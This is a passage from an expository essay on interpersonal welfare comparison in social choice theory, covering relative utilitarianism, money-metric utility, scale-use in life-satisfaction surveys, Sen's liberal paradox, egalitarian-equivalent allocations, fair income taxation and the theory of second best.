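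Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens had derived relative utilitarianism in 1999 from a weaker axiom, which covers only options that are exactly as good for every person as a single lottery. The axiom covers (6, 6, 3.5), which is as good for each person as a coin toss between Y and Z, but not (6, 6, 3). The newer proof is simpler, but it needs a stronger axiom and, for a society of three, at least ten possible options.

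The rule has two versions. One sets each person's scale using only the options being chosen between, while the other uses every option possible in the setting, available today or not. Suppose we choose between two policies for five children. Under the first, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies a long and terrifying death. Under the second, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If the scales cover only these two policies, each of the four children goes from 0 to 1 by gaining one toy, and the first policy wins by 4 to 1. With two options, this version is a majority vote. If the scales also cover possible policies under which one of the four would die, losing a toy barely lowers each of their scores, so the second policy scores nearly 5 and wins.

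The wider range is much better here, but somebody has to decide what counts as possible. Hausman's version of the rule uses everything the person has conceived of. He accepts that people who are good at imagining bliss then count as worse off, because their actual lives are further from the top of their range.

Giving everyone's utilities the same range can also be wrong when we know that one person has more at stake. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) gives the example of an item worth $100 to one person and $50 to another. It seems reasonable to give it to the first, but after rescaling, both value it at 1. In defence of rescaling, *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) points out that it stops people from outweighing everyone else by reporting enormous utilities. This is a good reason to rescale when people might exaggerate, but it doesn't show that the rescaled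 numbers measure welfare.

### Counting the differences people can feel

In 1881, Francis Edgeworth proposed a more physical unit, the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can perceive. If you like two spoons of sugar in your coffee, you may not taste the difference between 2 spoons and 1.95, or between 1.95 and 1.9, but still prefer 2 to 1.9. Edgeworth assumed that the smallest perceptible increase was equal for everybody, which he called "a first principle incapable of proof".

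Ng thinks it can be proved from a more basic axiom. In a society with an even number of people, a change is an improvement if at least half of them prefer it and nobody prefers the old situation. The other half may in fact lose a little, because people can't perceive very small losses. In an example with four people, 1 stands for a change right at the threshold of perception.

| | Ann | Ben | Cal | Dee |
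|---|---|---|---|---|
| First change | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Second change | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Both together | +2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

If the gains in the first change were slightly larger, Ann and Ben would notice them and society would be better off. If the losses were slightly larger, Cal and Dee would notice them and society would be worse off. If social welfare varies continuously, the first change must therefore leave it the same, and so must the second. Together the two changes raise Ann by two units and lower Dee by two. The same argument works for any two people from any starting point, so a unit always counts the same and society must add units up.

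The axiom seems plausible for a single change, but less so in this proof, which applies it no matter how badly off the losers already are. Someone who gives priority to the worst off can argue that an imperceptible loss to a miserable person still matters, because enough such losses add up to a perceptible one.

A more basic difficulty is that people differ in how finely they perceive things. Suppose Ann can detect a tenth of a spoon of sugar and Ben only a fifth. By Ng's method, going from one spoon to two gives Ann ten units of pleasure and Ben five, so if only one spoon is left, Ann should have it. But Ann might only be better at telling pleasures apart, just as a thermometer marked in tenths of a degree is more precise without making the room any warmer. Ng could reply that Ann really does get more pleasure. The method at least gives us something to test, which few of its rivals do, but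 it suits hedonists much better than people who think welfare includes more than feelings.

### Converting welfare into money

Economists who want to avoid measuring feelings often use money-metric utility, which is the amount of money a person would need, at a fixed set of reference prices, to be as well off by their own preferences as they are now. It requires only ordinal preferences and gives everyone a figure in pounds. Paul Samuelson, who helped to develop the measure, called adding these figures together a "perversion" and warned that "any such temptation should be resisted".

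*Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (Caradonna and Raines, 2026) gives an example of what can go wrong. There are three households and two goods, each with a current price of 1. Two households have an income of 1; one spends 20% of it on the first good and the other spends 50%. The third has an income of 2 and spends 80% on the first good. The government can raise one unit of revenue by taxing either good. Caradonna and Raines calculate the total loss in money-metric utility with reference prices of 2 and 1. The other two rows repeat their calculation with different reference prices.

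| Reference prices (first good, second good) | Loss from taxing the first good | Loss from taxing the second good |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1 | 1.55 | 1.31 |
| 1, 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1, 2 | 1.21 | 1.44 |

The government should tax the second good if we use the top row and the first good if we use the bottom row, even though nobody's income, tastes or purchases differ between the rows. Using current prices doesn't settle the choice, because the two taxes tie at those prices, and the prices will change anyway as soon as the government imposes the tax.

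Measuring welfare in money also favours people who have more to spend. In a case from *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, a monopolist charges students $20 and adults $35, or charges everyone $30 if the law forbids separate prices. Consumer surplus is the amount buyers would have been willing to pay above the price. With separate prices it is $10,000 for students and $61,250 for adults, a total of $71,250. With a single price it is $2,500 and $80,000, a total of $82,500. But if we rescale each group's surplus between the worst and best prices it could face, moving to a single price lowers the students' score from 0.25 to 0.06 and raises the adults' only from 0.25 to 0.33. Relative utilitarianism therefore favours separate prices if the groups are equally large. Under a single price, adults could compensate students and leave both groups better off than with separate prices, but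 they usually don't.

### Finding a common unit

Caradonna and Raines think that the trouble with money-metric sums is that the numbers may have no unit in common, even when they are all in pounds. They say exactly what a common unit would be. In their simplest example there are two goods, and person s has the utility function

uₛ(x₁, x₂) = vₛ(x₂) + x₁,

where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts of the goods. Economists call this form quasilinear. People may value the second good very differently, but an extra unit of the first always adds exactly 1 to everyone's utility. If the first good is bread, we can say that a change is worth three loaves to Ann and two to Ben, and use the loaf as a ruler.

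Few people value bread in this way, so Caradonna and Raines replace it with a virtual commodity. This is any rule φ for changing a situation x by an amount t, provided that adding zero changes nothing and that adding t and then t′ has the same effect as adding t + t′ at once. "Give everyone t more loaves" is such a rule. So is "increase everything by the same percentage". The virtual commodity is a common unit if

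u(φₜ(x)) = u(x) + t

for everybody's utility function u. This requires that more of it is always better for everyone, and that adding the same amount to two situations never reverses anyone's preference between them. If these conditions hold, the unit determines each person's utility function apart from a constant. Caradonna and Raines then prove that a planner who uses only this unit, and otherwise accepts conditions like Arrow's, must add up the utilities. Earlier theorists had assumed that units were comparable to reach this result, without explaining what would make them so.

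In the tax example, a percentage increase in everything a household consumes can serve as a common unit. Measured this way, the losses are 0.65 for a tax on the first good and 0.88 for a tax on the second, so the government should tax the first. This unit avoids reference prices, but choosing it is an ethical judgment, because it counts a 1% gain the same for a rich household as for a poor one. Many people will find that either too generous to the poor or not nearly generous enough.

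A common unit exists only if, from any situation, some small change would make everyone better off. No such change exists if the only question is how self-interested people should divide a fixed cake. Ann, Ben and Cal also lack a common unit if we treat their welfare numbers as von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities and let them choose lotteries over X, Y and Z, because every shift of probability from one option to another leaves at least one of them no better off.

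We can fix this by adding a disaster, D, in which everybody has 0. Now there are many common units, because moving probability from D to any other option helps all three people.

| Common unit | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving probability from D to Y | 3.4 | 3 | 3.2 |
| Moving probability from D to X | 3 | 6.33 | 3.87 |
| Raising the chances of X, Y and Z by the same percentage | 4.09 | 4.83 | 4.58 |

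Moving probability from D to Y helps Ann, Ben and Cal equally, since each has 5 in Y. If we count that gain as one unit for each person, the sums are the original totals divided by 5, and X wins. Moving probability from D to X gives Ann 10, Ben 6 and Cal only 1. If we count each of these gains as one unit instead, each point on Cal's original scale is worth ten of Ann's, and Y wins easily. With the percentage unit, utilities become logarithms, and adding them ranks the options by the product of the original numbers (60, 125 and 98). This is the Nash social welfare function, which bargaining theorists often use.

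Harsanyi's weighted sums, relative utilitarianism and the Nash rule all add up people's utilities but measure them in different units. Caradonna and Raines prove that, in a sufficiently diverse society of people who follow expected utility, these rules and certain mixtures of them are the only possibilities. This is progress because it excludes many arbitrary formulas. But Caradonna and Raines accept that choosing among the remaining units requires further economic or ethical considerations, and they do not claim that their numbers reflect what people feel.

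The same problem appears with ordinary goods. Suppose Ann thinks a bottle of wine is worth three loaves, while Ben thinks a loaf is worth two bottles. We can give Ann a bottle or Ben two loaves. The bottle is worth more to Ann than the two loaves are to Ben if we measure in loaves (3 against 2), but less if we measure in bottles (1 against 4).

### Asking people how satisfied they are

To find out how people's lives are going, Britain's Office for National Statistics asks them to rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10, and researchers routinely average the answers. Averaging assumes that people space their answers evenly along the scale, that they all use it in the same way, and that they keep using it in the same way over time. *What Cognitive Interviews Reveal about Life Satisfaction Measurement* lists all three as strong assumptions. Someone who moves from a poor country to a rich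 one may become more satisfied and still answer 7, because their idea of a 10 has changed.

Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, tested whether people use well-being scales in the same way. They had 3,358 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, rate 33 aspects of their own well-being with a slider from 0 to 100. The participants also answered 18 calibration questions, which should have the same true answer for everyone. In some they rated the life of a fictional person, and in others they judged something visible, such as how dark a circle is.

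People who rated the circles and fictional lives highly also tended to rate their own lives highly, and people who spread their answers widely on one kind of question did so on the other. Benjamin and colleagues found that they could describe most of this with two numbers per person, a shifter and a stretcher. Suppose the average person rates three circles at 30, 50 and 70. If Ann rates them at 40, 60 and 80, she shifts everything up by 10. If Ben rates them at 40, 50 and 60, he uses half as much of the scale. If Ann then rates her life at 80 and Ben rates his at 60, both answers correspond to an average person's 70.

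About three fifths of the variation in how people used the scale carried over from one kind of question to another. When people answered again after about seven weeks, roughly half the variation in the shifter and nearly 90% of the variation in the stretcher had persisted. As a check, the researchers asked people to rate their own height from 0 to 100, and the correction brought these ratings closer to their height in ordinary units.

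Differences in how people use well-being scales matter more for some questions than for others. Correcting for them hardly changed the estimated relationship between life satisfaction and characteristics such as age and income, though it did change some results for anxiety. But when the researchers removed both these differences and random errors in people's answers, the variation in well-being between people fell by more than half, so much of the apparent inequality came from how people answered. *A Happy Probability* (2024), a review of the evidence on how people use such scales, concluded that departures from a shared, evenly spaced scale were probably too small to overturn many practical conclusions. That seems reasonable for comparing large groups, but too optimistic for identifying a society's worst-off members.

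The sample was diverse but not representative. The method is also not ready for comparing Ann with Ben, because estimates for individuals are biased and noisy when they rest on only a few calibration questions. Benjamin and colleagues therefore correct averages and other group statistics instead. Ratings of circles also can't show whether Ann has an unusually high standard for a satisfying life in particular. Ratings of fictional lives might, but people imagine the missing details differently, perhaps in ways that reflect their own circumstances.

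Even if everyone used the scale identically, a step from 6 to 7 could be worth more to one person than to another, or less than a step from 3 to 4, as Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2026) point out in *Individual Utilities of Life Satisfaction Reveal Inequality Aversion Unrelated to Political Alignment*. They had 300 people in Britain rate several fictional lives and choose between gambles over the same lives, to separate how people use the scale from how much they value a step on it. A survey could then supply the levels, and the gambles could supply a value for each step. But using gambles again raises the question of whether utility from lotteries measures welfare.

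### Fact or convention?

Robbins would have said that we can't discover anything with these methods. If we can't observe other people's satisfaction, an exchange rate between Ann and Cal is at best a convention we adopt because we like its consequences. The philosopher Christian List argued in 2003 that this conclusion needs a further assumption. He compared the problem to translating an unknown language, where several translations may fit everything the speakers do. Several exchange rates may likewise fit the evidence, but it follows that none is correct only if we also assume there can be no facts beyond the evidence.

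Hausman thinks that if welfare is nothing more than the satisfaction of preferences, there is exactly one correct way to compare it between people. On this theory, a person who gets their worst possible outcome has no satisfaction at all, and nobody can have less than that. Two people at the bottom of their rankings must therefore be equally badly off, and two people at the top equally well off. So if preferences fit a cardinal scale with a top and a bottom, we have to measure everyone from 0 to 1. He doesn't appeal to fairness in this argument. But he accepts that the results are implausible, as in the case of the modest eater and the lover of caviar, and concludes that welfare is not the satisfaction of preferences.

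In *Extended preferences*, Broome (1998) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He argues that if preferences were our only source of information about welfare, we could not compare welfare between people. He thinks we can make such comparisons, so he concludes that we must have some other source. An economist could instead accept that preferences are the only source and conclude that such comparisons are impossible.

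It would be hard to accept that comparisons of welfare are only a matter of convention. Greaves and Lederman describe a man who donates $5 towards a mosquito net for a child in a malarial region. He loses much less than the child can expect to gain, and we are more confident of this than of any theory about preferences. We also use such judgements to test methods of comparing welfare. When the vote over the five children favoured an extra toy for each of the four, nobody would have said that this was just how the convention worked. A follower of Robbins can answer that our objection expresses our values. But we would object even if we disliked the fifth child, because that child would still lose more than the others gained.

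So some comparisons are probably matters of fact, mostly the easy ones. They restrict the exchange rate between Ann's welfare and Cal's to a range, as in Sen's partial comparability, and within that range a group may have to adopt a convention. It probably cannot do this neutrally, because Ann will prefer the unit that selects X, Cal will prefer the one that selects Y, and both units are consistent with all the evidence from their preferences.

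## Can a society choose fairly without comparing welfare?

If any exchange rate between Ann's welfare and Cal's will favour somebody, a society has a reason to look for a fair rule that doesn't compare welfare. Another reason is that welfare might be the wrong thing to compare, even if we could measure it perfectly. Sen did more than anyone to bring welfare comparisons into social choice theory, but he is also one of the main critics of relying on them alone.

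### Expensive tastes and adapted preferences

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined a man called Louis who deliberately cultivates a taste for rare wine and plovers' eggs. Suppose Louis needs £3 for each unit of welfare, while his neighbour, who is happy with beer and hens' eggs, needs £1. If they have £120 between them, maximin gives Louis £90 and the neighbour £30, so that each has 30 units. Few people think Louis has a claim to the extra £60.

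Suppose Louis has ordinary tastes but needs £3 because his disability requires costly equipment. The welfare numbers are the same as before, so a welfarist who uses maximin must divide the money the same way. This time many people would find the division fair. A welfarist can reply that paying for expensive tastes encourages people to acquire them, which leaves less for everybody. That's a good reason for a government not to pay for such tastes, but it doesn't explain why a claim based on them seems weaker than one based on disability even if nobody else will ever hear about it.

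Adapted preferences cause the opposite problem, because people who live with hardship often learn to want less. Sen's examples include beggars and oppressed housewives who take pleasure in small mercies. In a 1944 health survey he cites from Singur, near Calcutta, the year after the Bengal famine began, nearly half of the widowers called their health poor or indifferent. Only 2.5% of the widows did, although widows in India were generally among the most deprived. A child's weight, by contrast, doesn't depend on what the child has learned to expect. Sen also worked in Bengali villages to compare how malnourished the girls and boys were, as Broome recalls in *On Ethics and Economics*, his London Review of Books review of Sen's book of the same name.

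For this reason Sen proposed comparing capabilities, or what people are actually able to do and be, such as being well nourished or moving around freely. Rawls proposed comparing primary goods, including income and opportunities, which people can use whatever their aims.

Adapted preferences are a serious objection to measuring welfare by satisfaction. But a welfarist who counts health and freedom as part of welfare can agree that the widows were badly off. The case of Louis is harder for a welfarist, because even if the welfare numbers are right, we can still want to know why he needs the money.

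### Prude, Lewd and the book

*The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen, 1970) raises a different problem, about liberty. Two people, Prude and Lewd, have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it than let Lewd read it. Lewd would like to read it, but would like it even more if Prude had to.

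| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

A liberal society should presumably leave some personal matters to the person concerned, such as whether you sleep on your back or your belly. Sen applies this idea to the book:

1. If the choice is between Lewd reading it and nobody reading it, Lewd should decide. Society therefore ranks "Lewd reads it" above "nobody reads it".
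2. If the choice is between Prude reading it and nobody reading it, Prude should decide. Society therefore ranks "nobody reads it" above "Prude reads it".
3. Both of them prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it. By the Pareto condition, society therefore ranks "Prude reads it" above "Lewd reads it".

These three rankings form a circle, so whatever society chooses, some other option ranks above it. More generally, Sen's theorem shows that no rule can cover every combination of preferences, always leave a best option, respect unanimous preferences, and give each of at least two people the final say over one pair of options.

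The proof does not use independence of irrelevant alternatives, so giving up that condition does not avoid the result. Better information about welfare does not avoid it either, because the rights in steps 1 and 2 apply however much anybody else gains or loses. The result also holds when people describe the same events differently. Mapping Ignorance reports that the philosopher Hun Chung proved a version of the theorem for this case.

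One suggestion is to let Prude and Lewd trade their rights by signing a contract under which Prude reads the book and Lewd doesn't. Both would prefer the result. Sen objected that enforcing the contract would be illiberal, because somebody would have to check that Prude was really reading.

James Buchanan objected that people never have the right to choose between complete states of society. They have rights over their own actions, and the state of society results from what everyone does. Erasmo reviews this objection in *The Impossibility of a Paretian (Il)liberal*, as part of the second of two rounds of debate. On Buchanan's account, Prude declines the book, Lewd accepts it, and there is no circle. But both would still prefer that Prude had read it, so rights and unanimity still conflict.

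A better reply is to examine why the two agree. Green (2019), in *J. S. Mill’s Liberal Principle and Unanimity*, distinguishes people's preferences from their interests. On Green's reading of Mill, a group may do whatever its members unanimously want as long as this doesn't damage the interests of anyone outside it, and merely disliking an action doesn't count as damage.

Suppose that reading the book is good for Lewd and bad for Prude, and that neither person's interests depend on what the other reads. Then both are better off if Lewd reads it than if Prude does. Applying the Pareto condition to interests instead of preferences therefore reverses step 3 and removes the circle. Society ranks "Lewd reads it" first, "nobody reads it" second and "Prude reads it" last.

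Green proves that Mill's principle and the Pareto principle permit exactly the same changes under certain conditions. One of these is that nobody objects to a change that leaves their own interests intact and that everyone else wants. Prude violates this condition by objecting to Lewd's reading, and Lewd violates it by wanting Prude to read when Prude would rather not. So the paradox is mostly a problem for people who want society to satisfy preferences of every kind, including preferences about other people's lives. Welfarists still face it if Prude's distress at the thought of Lewd reading is a loss of welfare, as a hedonist would have to say.

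Ng suggested in 1971 that liberal rights partly solve the problem of comparing how strongly people feel. You almost certainly care more than your neighbours do about how you sleep, so a society can leave that decision to you without measuring anyone's feelings. On this view, a right leads to the same result as a good comparison of welfare would have.

### In defence of welfarism

In *Welfarism and utilitarianism*, Ng later applied this thought to rights in general. He asks defenders of any right to explain why it matters, and then why that reason matters. If they say free speech matters because it deters dictatorship, he asks why we should deter dictatorship. He expects most people, if pressed, to eventually appeal to welfare.

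He may be right about most people. But someone whose final answer is "because people are entitled to run their own lives" has reached a foundation just as Ng has with welfare, and we can't find out which foundation is right by repeating the question.

Sen also objected that a welfarist must treat a tax and an act of torture as equally good if they lead to the same welfare numbers. Ng (1981), in *Welfarism*, responds that a ban on torture is not a basic value judgement, one that we would hold whatever the facts were. Torture in the real world causes terrible suffering, and officials who are allowed to use it in exceptional cases will probably use it in others, so a welfarist has strong reasons to support a complete ban. Ng (1990) adds that welfarism judges only consequences, so a welfarist can still condemn the torturer's motives.

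The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argued that anyone who gives weight to something other than welfare must sometimes oppose a unanimous preference. The two options described earlier both have welfare of (10, 6, 1), but the first involves a poor harvest and the second a broken promise. A non-welfarist might prefer the first. If everybody in the first option then loses a little money, their welfare falls to (9.99, 5.99, 0.99). If broken promises have any real weight, a small enough loss of welfare can't outweigh them, so the non-welfarist still prefers the first option even though Ann, Ben and Cal are all better off in the second.

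This argument is strong because it is hard to see for whose sake society would choose the first option. The argument assumes that there is a good everyone wants more of, such as money, and that tiny changes can't abruptly change the ranking. A non-welfarist could avoid the conclusion by using promises only to break ties, but then promises would hardly ever matter. Someone who thinks justice is worth some loss of welfare could accept the conclusion.

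Hockett (2007), in *The Impossibility of a Prescriptive Paretian*, replies that no one can recommend a policy on the basis of preferences alone. An adviser must first decide whose preferences count and how to combine them. That decision relies on a principle, and the adviser must think that following it makes the world better, even if everyone else's preferences conflict with it. Hockett is right that welfarism is a moral principle and not a neutral summary of what people want. But a welfarist adviser can believe that following the principle makes the world better only by making people's lives go better, and such an adviser has no reason to recommend something that is worse for everybody.

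Kaplow and Shavell's argument is also narrower than it seems. It shows that, for one set of people with one set of preferences, options with the same welfare numbers must tie. To conclude that *only* welfare numbers matter in every case, we also need independence of irrelevant alternatives, which carried the ranking of the tax over to the motorcycle accident in Sen's example. If we relax independence, a rule can respect unanimous preferences in every case and still depend on things other than welfare.

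### Sharing bread and wine

Fleurbaey (2007) argues in *Social choice and just institutions* that Arrow's impossibility theorem depends on unreasonable demands. Arrow's independence condition lets us consider which of two proposed shares Ann prefers, but not how she compares either one with a share that nobody has proposed.

The Borda count uses a little of this extra information, because it gives an option one point for every option that a person ranks below it. It put Z first, with 4 points to X's 3. But adding options to the list can change the result. Suppose somebody proposes two new options that Ann ranks between X and Z and that Ben and Cal rank below both. X now gets 9 points and Z gets 8, although nobody has changed their mind about X or Z. This makes the Borda count hard to defend as a measure of what is good for society, whatever its merits as a voting method.

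Pazner and Schmeidler (1978), in *Egalitarian Equivalent Allocations*, make better use of the extra information. Suppose Ann and Ben have 10 loaves of bread and 10 bottles of wine to share. Ann thinks a bottle is worth three loaves, while Ben values them equally and so cares only about how many items he gets.

We could give each of them 5 loaves and 5 bottles, but this would be wasteful, because both would gladly swap some of Ann's bread for some of Ben's wine. Pazner and Schmeidler look for a division without such waste in which Ann and Ben each find their share exactly as good as the same slice of all the bread and wine. A 60% slice, for example, is 6 loaves and 6 bottles. The last two columns of the table give the slice that each person finds as good as their share.

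| Division | Ann's share | Ben's share | Slice for Ann | Slice for Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 5 loaves, 5 bottles | 5 loaves, 5 bottles | 50% | 50% |
| All the wine to Ann | 10 bottles | 10 loaves | 75% | 50% |
| Egalitarian-equivalent | 8 bottles | 10 loaves, 2 bottles | 60% | 60% |

In the last division, Ann's 8 bottles are worth 24 loaves to her. A bundle of 6 loaves and 6 bottles is also worth 6 + 18 = 24 loaves to her, so she is indifferent between the two. Ben is indifferent between his share and that bundle too, because each contains 12 items. Ann and Ben therefore each do as well as if they had 60% of everything, although there is not enough for both to have that much.

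We needed to know only the amounts of bread and wine and which bundles Ann and Ben are each indifferent between. We could square every number in Ann's utility function and she would still be indifferent between the same bundles. We also never asked whether Ann enjoys her wine more than Ben enjoys his bread. Louis would therefore get nothing extra for being hard to please, and a person who had learned to be content with very little would not get less for it.

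This only partly solves the problem of adapted preferences, because poverty can also change which things people want more of. If a girl has learned to value schooling little compared with food, Pazner and Schmeidler's rule uses that preference without correcting it.

The division depends on using a slice of everything as the common measure. If we instead measure each share by how many loaves it is worth to its owner, the efficient division that equalises these amounts gives Ann 5 bottles and Ben everything else, so that each has the equivalent of 15 loaves. If we measure in bottles, Ann gets all 10 bottles and Ben gets the bread, so that each has the equivalent of 10 bottles. One advantage of slices is that nobody ends up worse off than under an equal split, since an equal split already gives both of them 50%. With loaves as the measure, Ann gets 5 bottles and no bread, which is worse for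 her than 5 bottles and 5 loaves.

With three people, egalitarian equivalence can produce a surprising inequality. Suppose Cal joins Ann and Ben, there are 15 loaves and 50 bottles to share, and Cal thinks a loaf is worth two bottles. The rule gives Ann 22 bottles, Ben 26 bottles, and Cal 15 loaves and 2 bottles. Each share is as good for its owner as 40% of all the loaves and bottles. But neither Ann nor Ben gets any bread, and Ben gets 4 more bottles than Ann because he minds going without bread more than she does. Ann might well object that the rule was supposed to share resources equally.

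Insisting that anyone who has more of everything is better off doesn't fix this, because it conflicts with respect for people's preferences. Ann finds 4 bottles of wine as good as 12 loaves of bread, and Ben finds 6 bottles as good as 6 loaves. If each has the wine, Ben has more, but if each has the bread, Ann has more. Neither of them cares which of the two situations they are in, so it would be odd if Ben were better off in one and Ann in the other.

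Fleurbaey (2007) argues in *Social choice and the indexing dilemma* that a fairness approach can preserve part of the idea. Egalitarian equivalence does so in at least one case: when two people both have slices of everything, it always counts the one with the larger slice as better off.

### From fair shares to income taxes

Pazner and Schmeidler's rule identifies the best division, but governments often have to choose between imperfect ones. Marc Fleurbaey and the economist François Maniquet therefore extend the approach to rank every division. One of their rules ranks divisions by their smallest slice and breaks ties by the next smallest, as leximin does with welfare. Here the egalitarian-equivalent division ranks first because its smallest slice is 60%. The other two both have a smallest slice of 50%, but giving Ann all the wine ranks above the equal split because her slice is then 75%.

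Their 2011 book, *A Theory of Fairness and Social Welfare*, explains why they favour the worst off so strongly. Suppose we accept only that it is good to transfer goods from a richer person to a poorer one with identical tastes, when nothing is lost in the transfer. Together with the Pareto condition and a weaker version of independence, this implies that the poorer person must have absolute priority, even if the richer person loses far more than the poorer one gains. Anyone who rejected leximin for ignoring the size of gains and losses will have the same worry here.

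Fleurbaey and Maniquet need a different measure for income taxes, because people differ in earning power as well as in tastes. They think that society should compensate people for low earning power but not for a taste for leisure. They therefore ask what hourly wage, free of tax and benefits, would be as good for a person as their current situation. For example, a person who can earn £10 an hour might work 40 hours a week and keep £360 of the £400. If that person would also choose to work 40 hours at an untaxed £9, their equivalent wage is £9.

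If everyone could earn £10 an hour, abolishing taxes would give everyone an equivalent wage of £10. There would be no reason to take money from people who work long hours and give it to people who prefer free time. For cases where earning power differs, *Fair Income Tax* (2006) derives a simple test for tax systems: the highest average tax rate over the range of incomes that the least skilled can earn should be as low as possible.

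Suppose the least skilled can earn at most £400 a week, and the government can afford either of two plans. Plan A pays £200 to people with no earnings and gradually reduces the payment to £50 at earnings of £400. Plan B pays £100 to everyone in this range. A payment counts as a negative tax. Under both plans it is smallest relative to earnings at £400, so the highest average tax rate is −12.5% under plan A and −25% under plan B. The test favours plan B, which gives more to low-paid people who work full time. A government that wanted to make the lowest income as high as possible would choose plan A.

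These results use only ordinal preferences, and they can apply when a government knows what people earn but not what they could earn. Economists had generally thought that designing taxes with such limited information required comparisons of well-being, so Fleurbaey is right to count this as an achievement.

But much depends on what we count as a taste. Someone who works few hours because of chronic pain, or to look after a parent, does not simply like leisure. If we decide that some people can't earn anything, the range of incomes in the test shrinks to zero, so only the payment to people without earnings matters, and plan A wins.

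### Is this still comparison?

Egalitarian equivalence fits the revised view that Baccelli defends, since it compares Ann and Ben by the fraction of all the goods that each finds as good as their own share. It does seem to refute the old view that a satisfactory rule must compare people's welfare. Arrow noted in 1951 that we might compare people through other options, and in 1967 he wrote that irrelevant alternatives could be useful for such comparisons.

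In Baccelli's precise version of the revised claim, a rule compares welfare if it uses more than each person's order of preference, and it compares other facts about people if it violates independence. By Arrow's theorem, a rule that respects unanimity and avoids dictatorship must make at least one of these comparisons.

Baccelli also points out that a society can satisfy independence without assuming that people's welfare scales share a unit. Suppose each person's scale has a meaningful zero but its own arbitrary unit, and all the numbers are positive. We can then rank options by multiplying everyone's welfare together. Doubling Cal's numbers doubles every product, so the ranking stays the same. The rule satisfies independence because the ranking of two options depends only on people's welfare in those two. But it still compares people, because a 10% gain for Ann counts the same as a 10%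 gain for Cal.

Baccelli answers Fleurbaey and Hammond's objection about the choice of a dictator by saying that a dictatorship compares only people's names, a comparison that the condition against dictatorship already rules out. The remaining claim is about rankings, resources or welfare, and it could have been false. His general argument assumes that a rule processes each person's preferences in a particular way, and some rules based on market prices need further work to fit this description. Fleurbaey seems to have moved closer to Baccelli's view, since his book with Maniquet describes their method as constructing indices of well-being from preferences that are not themselves comparable.

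Baccelli's claim seems correct, but a follower of Robbins could consistently accept it. We can count Ann's bottles without seeing into her mind, and her choices can show whether she would swap them for 6 loaves and 6 bottles. So the old view holds only without its most controversial part.

Whether this is good enough depends on whether we wanted to avoid comparing welfare because it is difficult or because welfare is the wrong thing to compare. Suppose Ann is severely depressed and Ben is not. She may still find 8 bottles exactly as good as 60% of everything, so under egalitarian equivalence she and Ben are equally well placed. We could add mental health to the list of goods and ask how much bread and wine she would give up to be well. But if we do this because her life is going badly, we are judging how well people's lives go before we decide which goods to compare.

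## What does "second best" mean?

A society that has agreed how to rank its options may still be unable to have its first choice. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal rank options by total welfare, and X, which has the largest total, is impossible. They can look down their list and take Z instead. Governments rarely have such a list. They have rules, such as charging people what a good costs to produce. The argument for these rules is that following all of them leads to the best result. In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved that when a government has to break one rule, continuing to follow the others is often a mistake.

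The first best is the best option without an extra constraint, and the second best is the best option that satisfies that constraint. The political theorist David Wiens (2015) points out in *Assessing Ideal Theories* that the second best could rank 47th rather than second, if the constraint rules out the 46 options above it. The idea is older than the theorem, and the encyclopedia article *Theory of Second Best* traces it to Pareto's work on free trade and protection.

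### Lipsey and Lancaster's theorem

Wiens (2019), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, sets out the proof, which starts from two functions:

- An objective F(x₁, …, xₙ), which society wants to make as large as possible. In the economic version, the x's are amounts of goods and F is social welfare.
- A constraint G(x₁, …, xₙ) = 0, which describes the combinations of goods that society is able to produce.

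Let Fᵢ be the extra welfare from slightly more of good i, and Gᵢ the extra resources it uses up. At the first best,

Fᵢ/Fₙ = Gᵢ/Gₙ

for every good i. The left side is how much of good n people would willingly give up for a little more of good i. The right side is how much of good n they would have to give up to produce it. If the two sides differed, society could gain by making more of one good and less of the other. When every price equals marginal cost, the two sides are equal for every good.

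Now suppose that something, perhaps a monopoly, blocks the condition for good 1, so that

F₁/Fₙ = kG₁/Gₙ, where k is not 1.

The best that society can do under both constraints satisfies

Fᵢ = βGᵢ + μHᵢ.

Hᵢ is the effect of slightly more of good i on the gap between F₁/Fₙ and kG₁/Gₙ, which has to stay at zero. β and μ measure how much the two constraints cost society. If we divide the equation for good i by the equation for good n, we get

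Fᵢ/Fₙ = (βGᵢ + μHᵢ)/(βGₙ + μHₙ).

This matches the original condition only if the μ terms cancel. Usually they don't, because changing the amount of good i or good n also changes how much of good 1 people have. That effect didn't matter at the first best, but it matters now because people have too little of good 1.

For a worked example, suppose a person divides one day between making good 1, making good 2 and leisure, l. A full day's work makes one unit of either good. We want to maximise

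ln x₁ + ln x₂ + ln l, with x₁ + x₂ + l = 1,

where ln is the natural logarithm. The first best is a third of each, for a total of −3.296. But sector 1 must charge 1.5 times marginal cost, with the profits going back to the person as income. The person then buys good 1 until l/x₁ = 1.5. If sector 2 charges p times marginal cost, l/x₂ = p, and since everything adds up to 1, l = 1/(5/3 + 1/p). The total is therefore −3 ln(5/3 + 1/p) − ln p − ln 1.5, which is highest when p = 1.2.

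| Price in sector 2 | x₁ | x₂ | l | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal cost | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 | −3.348 |
| 1.2 times marginal cost | 0.267 | 0.333 | 0.4 | −3.337 |
| 1.5 times marginal cost | 0.286 | 0.286 | 0.429 | −3.353 |

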